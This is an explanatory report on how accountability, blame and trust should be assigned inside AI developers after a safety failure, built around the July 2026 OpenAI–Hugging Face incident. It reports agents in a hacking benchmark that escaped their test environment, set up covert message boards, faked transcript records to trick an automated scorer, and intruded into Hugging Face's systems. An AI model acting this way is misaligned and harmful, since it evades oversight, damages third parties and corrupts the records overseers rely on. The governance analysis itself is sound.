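# How accountability should be assigned inside AI developers after a safety failure

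## What accountability, blame and trust mean after a safety failure

When an AI company's system causes serious harm, or nearly does, someone has to decide who should answer for the failure, to whom, and with what consequences. The company's board faces this question in the first week, before anyone has the full facts. Scholars and safety regulators worked on it long before AI companies existed, mostly in government, nuclear power and aviation, and the useful vocabulary comes from those fields.

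The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 raised the question of accountability for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. As Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more. The episode was therefore partly a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states had opened inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’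 Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

The standard definition of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. An actor can be a person or a whole organisation, and the forum must be a specific person or body, such as a board, a court or a legislative committee.

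This definition is narrower than everyday usage. Publishing a long incident report, as OpenAI did in August 2026, is transparency, and it gives forums information they can use. But a member of the public who reads the report cannot make the company answer a follow-up question. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, though not that they occur, and deliberately avoids the word "sanction" because a forum may block a decision or secure redress without punishing anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) applies the same idea to AI laboratories. It proposes a written record of every consequential decision, with a named owner for each, but concedes that the record alone provides only answerability. It argues that naming an owner serves no real purpose unless the explanation can lead to correction, repair, institutional change or a penalty.

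A board holds the chief executive to account and must itself answer to regulators and courts, so directors who ask what managers knew should expect to be asked what they knew themselves. Outside bodies will not all apply the same standard. A court looks for breaches of law, while a legislative committee may care more about whether the company's priorities were defensible, so a company that satisfies one may still have to answer to the other.

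An invented example helps distinguish accountability from related concepts such as blame and trust. At an AI company, a night-shift engineer sees an alert about odd network traffic from a test, follows the written procedure, and restarts the test. AI agents in the test then delete a supplier's records.

- The engineer bears causal responsibility, since the restart was one of the causes of the loss.
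- The engineer deserves little moral blame, because the procedure allowed the restart and nobody had told the night shift about a similar alert a month earlier. A product manager who knew about that alert, and dropped a safety check anyway to save two days, deserves a good deal more.
- The company may have a legal liability to compensate the supplier, possibly whether or not any employee behaved badly.
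- The head of research, who was on holiday, is accountable. Testing is that person's remit, so the board can demand an explanation, judge it and withhold a bonus.

A board that fires the engineer has acted on the causal question and ignored the rest.

### The problem of many hands

Real cases are harder because many more people are involved and each did a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to assign all the responsibility to the person at the top or to spread it over the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to look at what each person caused and chose.

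Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A company has an obvious interest in describing fragmented responsibility as a void.

AI development is prone to the problem because different teams tend to handle training, evaluation, security and release. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The abilities to build, check and stop a system also belong to different people, and no structure connects them.

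The July incident fits this description, at least by OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed. Their security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within a week. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways the developer did not intend. In a large company, different teams would probably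 handle these two kinds of problem.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues give a less forgiving reading, describing the May observations as warning signs that OpenAI ignored. Who should be held accountable depends on which account is right. Most of the fault lies in how the company had arranged its teams if the information was not passed on, but with the people involved if they understood the warning and carried on. OpenAI's account is the more comfortable one for the company, which said in August that it was still reviewing the practices behind its response.

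Some experimental evidence from teams of AI agents suggests that naming a responsible person helps, though the finding may not carry over to people. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), teams were less likely than single agents to fix a harm they had discovered. Appointing one agent as safety lead restored the single-agent pattern, but giving the team a safety document did not. Three behaviours (testing for harm, discovering it and fixing it) accounted for most of the safety gap between teams and single agents, as one would expect if responsibility had diffused.

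A board can rule out holding the model itself accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, note that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, or make it feel remorse. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they also argue that some arrangements of people and systems leave no one capable of answering for a failure. That may be true of an open-source agent whose operator nobody can identify, but it fits a developer's internal tests poorly. OpenAI is right that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions, but humans chose to run the tests under reduced safeguards and restarted them.

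Bovens lists four options for whom the forum should pursue: the organisation as a body, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation because it spares them from sorting out who did what. Bovens finds the individual approach the fairest for penalties. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts penalties on organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible. He argues that this makes its members all equally guilty or all excused, and that some of them will suffer the consequences anyway.

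Thompson also admits that individual responsibility cannot always account for all of the harm. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, everyone's personal share can add up to far less than the total. He proposes appointing overseers who are responsible from then on for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it. This still requires finding out what individuals did. The commission on the attacks of September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and wrote that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Thompson complains that nobody could tell from this which offices needed redesigning.

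### Safety culture and just culture

When nobody acts on a warning, the reason often has more to do with how the organisation habitually handles warnings than with one person's judgement. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" for this in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. A workable definition for an AI developer is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how the organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals.

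The competition between safety and other goals matters because any company will put safety first when it has nothing to lose by doing so. The IAEA group expected a nuclear operator's policy to let safety override production and project schedules. It also expected every operator to reply that it already did this, so it told readers to look for tangible signs of it.

One such sign may have appeared in September 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the incident, that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story, in which executives reply that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper had seen messages in which the employees raised their concerns,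 but its report that no new security protocols followed relies on anonymous workers. If the account is right, it is close to a textbook case of a schedule overriding safety.

Whether people give warnings also depends on what happens to those who do. A just culture is a policy that treats honest error with support and learning, and reserves punishment for reckless or malicious conduct. European aviation law includes a version of this policy. According to the Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body*, the law bars employers from punishing staff for reporting a safety event, or for being mentioned in someone else's report, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate rule-breaking. These exceptions matter as much as the protection, and applying them takes a careful test to distinguish error from recklessness. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that people should be judged on their decisions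 rather than the outcomes, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly is defensible. They warn that penalising bad outcomes alone encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

### Trust and warranted trust

Companies often talk about rebuilding trust after a failure. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the sensible aim is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. She calls simply having more trust "a stupid aim", since people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a company can be very good at building models but unreliable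 about acting on its own alarms.

Warranted trust rests on good evidence of competence, honesty and reliability. A company cannot create it alone, because other people have to give it, but the company can behave well and supply evidence that outsiders can use. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her.

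Opinion polls are little help here because they measure attitudes, and a board should care whether those attitudes are justified. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cites a British poll in which 90% of respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but the poll doesn't measure whether any particular doctor deserves that trust. Her argument doesn't depend on whether trust is declining, a point on which she is not quite consistent. In the lecture she says polls generally show a decline, and in the talk she finds little evidence of one.

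### Three responses and two tests

Boards and regulators have three broad responses to a failure, and can combine them.

Resignation is the most visible response to a failure. A resignation is symbolic when it signals a leader's contrition but leaves the causes of the failure in place. Thompson is sceptical even of the milder ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" and stays. Such leaders typically suffer few consequences, at least in politics, and the search for others responsible often stops early.

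An individual sanction is a penalty on a named person: dismissal, prosecution, lost pay, a fine or a ban from office. It overlaps with resignation when a board forces a leader out. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wants OpenAI's management replaced, and wants the board held liable if it does nothing.

Structural reform is a lasting change to authority, procedures, incentives or outside checks. OpenAI's announced response leans this way, with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. A repair that fixes a single flaw is not structural reform. OpenAI also made repairs in early July, but acknowledges that by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave each other messages. A structural reform would change, for example, who has the authority to restart a test after an alarm and what they must know before they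 do.

The two tests of each response are whether it gives outsiders good reason to trust the company and whether it makes the next failure less likely. O'Neill similarly asks whether any system of accountability makes performance more trustworthy and whether it helps people place and refuse trust intelligently. She thinks some systems do neither.

The two tests leave out what Bovens calls the "ritual, purifying function" that public account-giving can have, which lets victims voice their grievances and brings a bad episode to a close. A resignation may achieve that, and the people harmed may value it, but it is not evidence about how the next test run will go. The two tests can also give different results. A strict new rule for stopping dangerous test runs might prevent the next escape and still give outsiders no reason for confidence, if nobody outside the company can check that staff follow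 it. Firing the night-shift engineer in the invented example would fail both tests, and might teach the rest of the shift to keep quiet about alerts.

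## Finding out what happened before deciding who is to blame

A board should investigate a safety failure before deciding who is to blame. If it fires the night-shift engineer based on the first record anyone opened, it may later find records of an earlier alert and a dropped safety check that point to other people. By then, the company has given its account in public and the person who knew most about that night has left. The board should first preserve the records, then meet the legal deadlines for reporting, appoint investigators who do not report to the managers under review, set the scope of the investigation, and publish the findings.

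### Preserving the records

A company has to start preserving records within hours of a failure, before anyone knows whose will matter. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI, shows how much an outside investigator will later want: emails, text messages, meeting notes and every draft. For any document that no longer exists, OpenAI must name whoever destroyed it and give the date and the reason. To be able to comply, a company has to switch off automatic deletion for everyone from the staff on call to the chief executive.

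AI agents can also tamper with the logs that investigators rely on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity around the July intrusion. In roughly 7% of them, an agent had faked part of the record, for example by making a command appear to return something it had not. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer that graded the agents' work, not any human. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an investigator would need to resolve the conflict before relying on the logs.

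Other parts of the record were missing. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and system resets had wiped small pieces of many transcripts. OpenAI preserved evidence better on 5 July, when its responders took a compromised service offline and kept a copy of its storage.

### Meeting the reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines start while the company is still working out what happened. The rules written specifically for AI developers are new, and not all of them apply yet.

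| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
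| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | The same incidents, with fixed deadlines | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; OpenAI has signed |
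| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The July incident does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 recognises. Two require a death or an injury. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. That leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either side, because the agents faked records and broke out of their test environment, but the deception was aimed at a scorer.

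The EU code's five-day deadline looks like a better match because it covers cyberattacks involving a model. However, the Act's duties apply to models a company has put on the EU market. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

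OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, a day after it connected its agents with the intrusion, which is quick by any of these standards. The announcement was not a filing with a regulator, though. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face and the vendor of the software its agents had exploited, but it does not mention reporting to a regulator. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company filed one.

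The deadlines also share a weakness. The clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that monitors its tests badly gets more time to report. The intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' part in it until 20 July.

### Appointing investigators and fixing the scope

Investigators should not answer to anyone whose decisions they are examining. At OpenAI, that rules out the heads of research and security, whose teams ran the tests and handled the alerts. It probably also rules out the chief executive, given the newspaper report that two employees had warned top executives about monitoring months earlier.

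The obvious alternative is for the board to investigate, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee might do this. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that sits above the company. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year of the company's restructuring the foundation's board must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the committee's chair. That gives the chair some distance from management. But the committee oversees safety and security practices, so a full inquiry would have to cover its own performance. It would therefore do better to hire outsiders and commit in advance to publishing their findings.

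The inquiry needs to cover what people knew and decided as well as what the system did, and the period it examines needs to start before the first warning. An inquiry into the July intrusion that began with the July alerts would miss the observation in May. The board should set the scope before the interviews begin, because once findings arrive somebody will have a reason to narrow it, but investigators should be free to widen it.

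Outside forums need a published account to do their work. The account must give dates, roles and reasons, but it need not name junior staff. The company should also tell readers what it removed. Wijk and colleagues set a useful precedent by opening their report with a statement on whether OpenAI's redactions had affected anything important to their conclusions.

### Why aviation keeps blame out of safety investigations

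Aviation has worked on these problems for much longer. The international standard for investigating air accidents is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent, and states must keep its work separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings about fault. They must also protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and should finish within a year if they can.

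This separation encourages people to speak candidly. The person who can best explain why someone ignored an alarm is often the person who ignored it. If that person expects to lose their job or face prosecution, any competent lawyer will advise them to say very little. Investigators looking for a culprit also tend to stop too early, once they know that the engineer restarted the test. To prevent the next accident, they need to know why restarting it seemed sensible at three in the morning, and only the engineer can tell them. The effect of this separation on aviation safety is hard to measure, because flying has become safer for many reasons at once.

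Annex 13 restricts the use of what people told the safety investigators, but a prosecutor or an employer can still collect documents, question the same witnesses and act on the results. Such a system therefore doesn't have to let the culpable escape, though that is the usual objection to it. The drawbacks are that two groups investigate the same events, often slowly, and that the second may not have access to the most candid evidence.

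The objection has more force inside an AI company, because there may be no second process to decide who is responsible. A board that commissions a blame-free review, publishes the technical lessons and stops there has in effect excused its managers, perhaps without meaning to. An AI company also lacks the legal protection that makes aviation's promise believable. It can promise not to use a safety interview to discipline anyone, but it cannot promise that a state attorney general will never obtain the notes.

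The best available arrangement is probably two inquiries, one after the other. The first is a safety inquiry, which establishes what happened and why. A smaller inquiry then judges people's conduct, gathering its own documents and conducting its own interviews. Staff should know which inquiry they are talking to, and that neither can protect them from a subpoena.

### The incident as a sequence of decisions

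Most of what outsiders know about the July incident comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. Much of that report concerns the agents, but it also gives an account of what people did, starting before any alarm.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The company had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI examined that estimate after the damage, as part of its investigation. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved ones. It had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, and much less on research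 tests like these.

Agents had been leaving files in a shared software store since April, and in May they began using it as a message board. An internal team noticed the message board around 26 May and saw forbidden internet access at about the same time. OpenAI describes no response to either. The agents were in training at the time, on different work from the later hacking tests, which may be part of the reason nobody connected their behavior with those tests.

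On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents had obtained administrator access to the store the day before, but responders found evidence of that only in July.

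This was the clearest chance to stop, although some accounts make it look clearer than it was. The timeline by Nguyen and colleagues lists roughly 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. But Wijk and colleagues, who produced those figures, counted them between 8 and 13 July, on a message board that did not exist in June. The staff on call saw something alarming, but they did not see what those figures describe.

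Late on 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and on 6 July told the vendor about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident did not know of the message board, but its own responders had identified one eight days earlier. The information had reached the response staff but not the leaders, which is a more specific failure than the one in May, when a research team did not know whom to tell. The logs also show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on 6 July, the day before the restart. It is unclear whether anyone looked at them.

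**8–13 July.** The restrictions held for about two days. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and that evening they set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, and according to Wijk and colleagues it launched more on 10 and 11 July, as the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was beginning. About 700 agents eventually took part in the intrusion. They used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, gained administrator-level access to parts of the systems, and copied private code and data. No alarm led anyone at OpenAI to intervene.

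Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face login details, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on 21 July. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that Hugging Face had by then detected and disrupted the intrusion by itself.

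OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July but shut down the models in stages. It reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, and it ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 28 July it disclosed that its agents had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms. It then found one more version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July, 64 days after the first observation.

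The office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after each warning in the spring and summer. That is slightly unfair about July, when the company paused the hacking tests and made real repairs before restarting them. But the restart may be the hardest decision to defend, because OpenAI already knew that agents in its tests had seized control of an internal service, and it resumed within two days.

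### OpenAI's own investigation

OpenAI's report is more detailed than companies' reports on security failures usually are. It gives times to the minute and includes admissions that a cautious lawyer might have cut, such as the advice of 27 June and the gap in what leaders knew. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which amounts to admitting that it could have prevented the intrusion with tools it was able to build within weeks.

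The report's account of the people involved is its weakest part. It concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review, which was still under way. It reasonably omits names, but it also omits almost everyone's role. On 27 June, "on-call response staff" advised continuing, but the report does not give the rank of the person who accepted the advice. It says that the tests "resumed" on 7 July, but not who resumed them.

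Outside help does not fill this gap. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings and suggest improvements, and describes it as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire experts this way, and in the United States it can allow them to claim legal privilege over the experts' work. If OpenAI made such a claim, which would not prove it had anything to hide, a board member could read CrowdStrike's full findings while a regulator might have to contest the claim to see them. The Alabama subpoena covers this possibility by requiring OpenAI to list every document it withholds, with the author, the recipients and the grounds.

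### The METR and Redwood review

The most independent account so far comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They set out their terms openly, which makes the review easy to judge.

They agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. Both parties agreed to exclude everything else, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May and everything after the company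 found out.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, after OpenAI twice invited them back when gaps in the data emerged. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They worked from data that OpenAI extracted for them and had no direct access to its systems. They also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They interviewed nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some of them.

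Within those limits, the work looks careful. The reviewers tested whether OpenAI had given them the relevant transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also drew their own conclusion about the agents' aims rather than repeating OpenAI's. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, whereas the reviewers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

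The review's main weakness, which the reviewers themselves stress, is how they read the data. There was far too much for three people, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion. The agents made errors that the reviewers took some time to catch, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on, had warned that changes to how OpenAI's Astra model reasons could make future investigations of this kind harder.

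All seven questions, though, are about the agents or the test, and none covers what anyone at OpenAI knew or decided. That is a problem for a board deciding who should answer for the incident. The review is good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it should not reassure anyone about OpenAI's management, which it did not examine. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley made a similar complaint in September, calling the outside review incomplete and limited in scope.

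### The official inquiries

Public authorities can ask the questions that METR and Redwood could not, and some can compel answers. Their inquiries differ a good deal in power and purpose.

Members of Congress acted first, mostly by letter. On 10 August, Representative Casar's office asked when OpenAI could have stopped the incident and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk. These are the right questions, but an individual member's letter has no legal force, and Casar complained in a follow-up letter that key questions remained unanswered. In September, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee he chairs, with 16 questions due by 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accused the company of redacting important details and called its continued testing reckless.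 TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for answers by 24 September, including about the restrictions on the outside reviewers. OpenAI publicly replied to the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the report leaves out who decided what.

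The states have gone further. In a joint letter in August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who report wrongdoing from retaliation, and halt the tests until it could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement also wrongly describes OpenAI as "releasing" an experimental model, when the model escaped from an internal test. Different people approve releases and internal tests, so an investigator who starts from this description will look for the wrong people.

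The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced the state's subpoena on 24 August. Of the demands made public, its 16 requests come closest to covering individual decisions. In the first, the state asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent involved in the intrusion or in the tests that led to it. In the eighth, it asks for the identity of everyone who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The eighth request is an efficient way to find out who knew what, but it also shows why aviation protects its witnesses. An engineer deciding whether to report a concern now knows that doing so may put their name in a state investigator's file. The engineer cannot be sure that Alabama means them no harm, although it probably doesn't, and it had signed the joint letter asking OpenAI to protect people who raise concerns.

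More subpoenas followed in the autumn. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents with its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) described the subject as possible harm to consumers, and *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted OpenAI's promise to engage constructively. On 2 November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year before, had served its own subpoena. Delaware's subpoena may prove the most relevant to the board,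 because the state negotiated the terms on which the foundation oversees the company. A separate investigation by several states into possible harm to users, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, began before the incident and so was not a response to it.

OpenAI's board should not wait for all this. Each authority works from its own statute. Alabama is investigating deceptive trade practices and the FTC is investigating consumer harm, and either could settle without establishing who approved the restart on 7 July. At the start of November, Nguyen and colleagues could still trace nearly everything publicly known to four sources: OpenAI's report, the METR and Redwood review, a Hugging Face blog post, and a conference talk by OpenAI's security researchers. They also noted at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI that other companies or outside researchers had disclosed.

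### What nobody outside OpenAI knows

The published accounts establish fairly well what the agents did and when the alarms went off. On the human decisions they leave these questions open:

- Who saw the agents' activity in late May, whom did they tell, and could any of those people have stopped the training?
- Who advised on 27 June that the test could continue, who accepted that advice, and did they have any written rule to apply?
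- Why did the responders' knowledge of the message board in June not reach the leaders handling the July incident?
- Who authorised the restart on 7 July, what did they know, and did a release schedule influence them?
- Was anyone watching the tests between 8 and 13 July, and who launched the additional agents?
- Why did the last version of the model stay in operation for nine days after OpenAI had identified its agents' role?
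- What had executives and the Safety and Security Committee heard before 19 July? OpenAI describes regular reports to executives only after it had grasped the scale of the problem.
- Did the company notify any regulator, and when?

An investigator with access to alert logs, internal messages and perhaps twenty people could probably answer most of these questions within a few weeks. OpenAI's board can grant that access without waiting for a subpoena.

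## How companies and regulators avoid blame, and how to tell

Most of the open questions about the July incident concern human decisions, and the people who could answer them may have something to lose by answering. Political scientists have spent about forty years studying blame avoidance, which is conduct meant to reduce the blame a person or organisation receives, whether or not it reduces harm. Lying is the crudest method, but carefully selecting true statements can also work and is much harder to detect.

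### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" that makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. If a tax change costs a thousand households $100 each and saves another thousand the same amount, the minister should expect more anger than gratitude. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, blame others, leave unpopular decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular side. They will even give up power over decisions that could have brought them credit.

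The same bias affects how officials judge the people below them. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, researchers Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the results were poor. The bias may be weaker in elections than Weaver thought, since voters appear to reward governments for expanding welfare about as much as they punish them for cutting it.

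AI executives don't face voters, but like elected officials, they get little public credit when a safety test stays inside its sandbox and face subpoenas when one escapes. Unlike most officials, they can also make a lot of money by moving fast. Fear of blame may therefore influence them less before a failure than after it, when they have already collected those rewards. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which people arrange in advance, from the reactive kind. An investigator needs to look for both, and won't find the anticipatory kind in press statements.

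### Three families of strategy

The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the strategies into three families in *The Blame Game* (2011). All three have counterparts in AI.

- Presentational strategies change how people see a failure. OpenAI's first statement about the July incident, which Common Dreams quotes, described the intrusion as "something we expect to become more commonplace" as models improve. The admission that OpenAI's own models were responsible came in the next sentence.
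- Agency strategies change who holds responsibility, usually by delegation. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its self-driving software would change lanes only after the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal. The software would do the driving, but the driver would have authorised it.
- Policy strategies change what the organisation does, so that there is less to be blamed for. Google's self-driving car programme gave up on cars that hand control back to a human in difficult moments, having decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem.

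Blame avoidance isn't always bad. In the Google example, the company stopped relying on something people do badly, whatever its motive. Blame avoidance also doesn't work reliably. The aftermath of failures in the school exam systems of Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002 raised doubts about whether spin or delegation protects ministers much.

### Moving blame down to an employee

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the standing instructions that Elon Musk's company xAI gives its chatbot, included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't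 "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompts.

That explanation puts the blame on a newcomer and a rival company. It may be right about who wrote the line. But Babuschkin also said, according to eWeek, that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change. If so, the company's review process was faulty, and helping new employees absorb the culture would not fix it.

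In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. Nearly two days later, xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that circumvented code review (Newsday, 2025). This time xAI promised to publish its prompts and to add checks so that staff could not change them without review. The promise was more useful than the February explanation, but it also undermined that explanation, because someone could still change the prompt alone three months after Babuschkin said the system was working.

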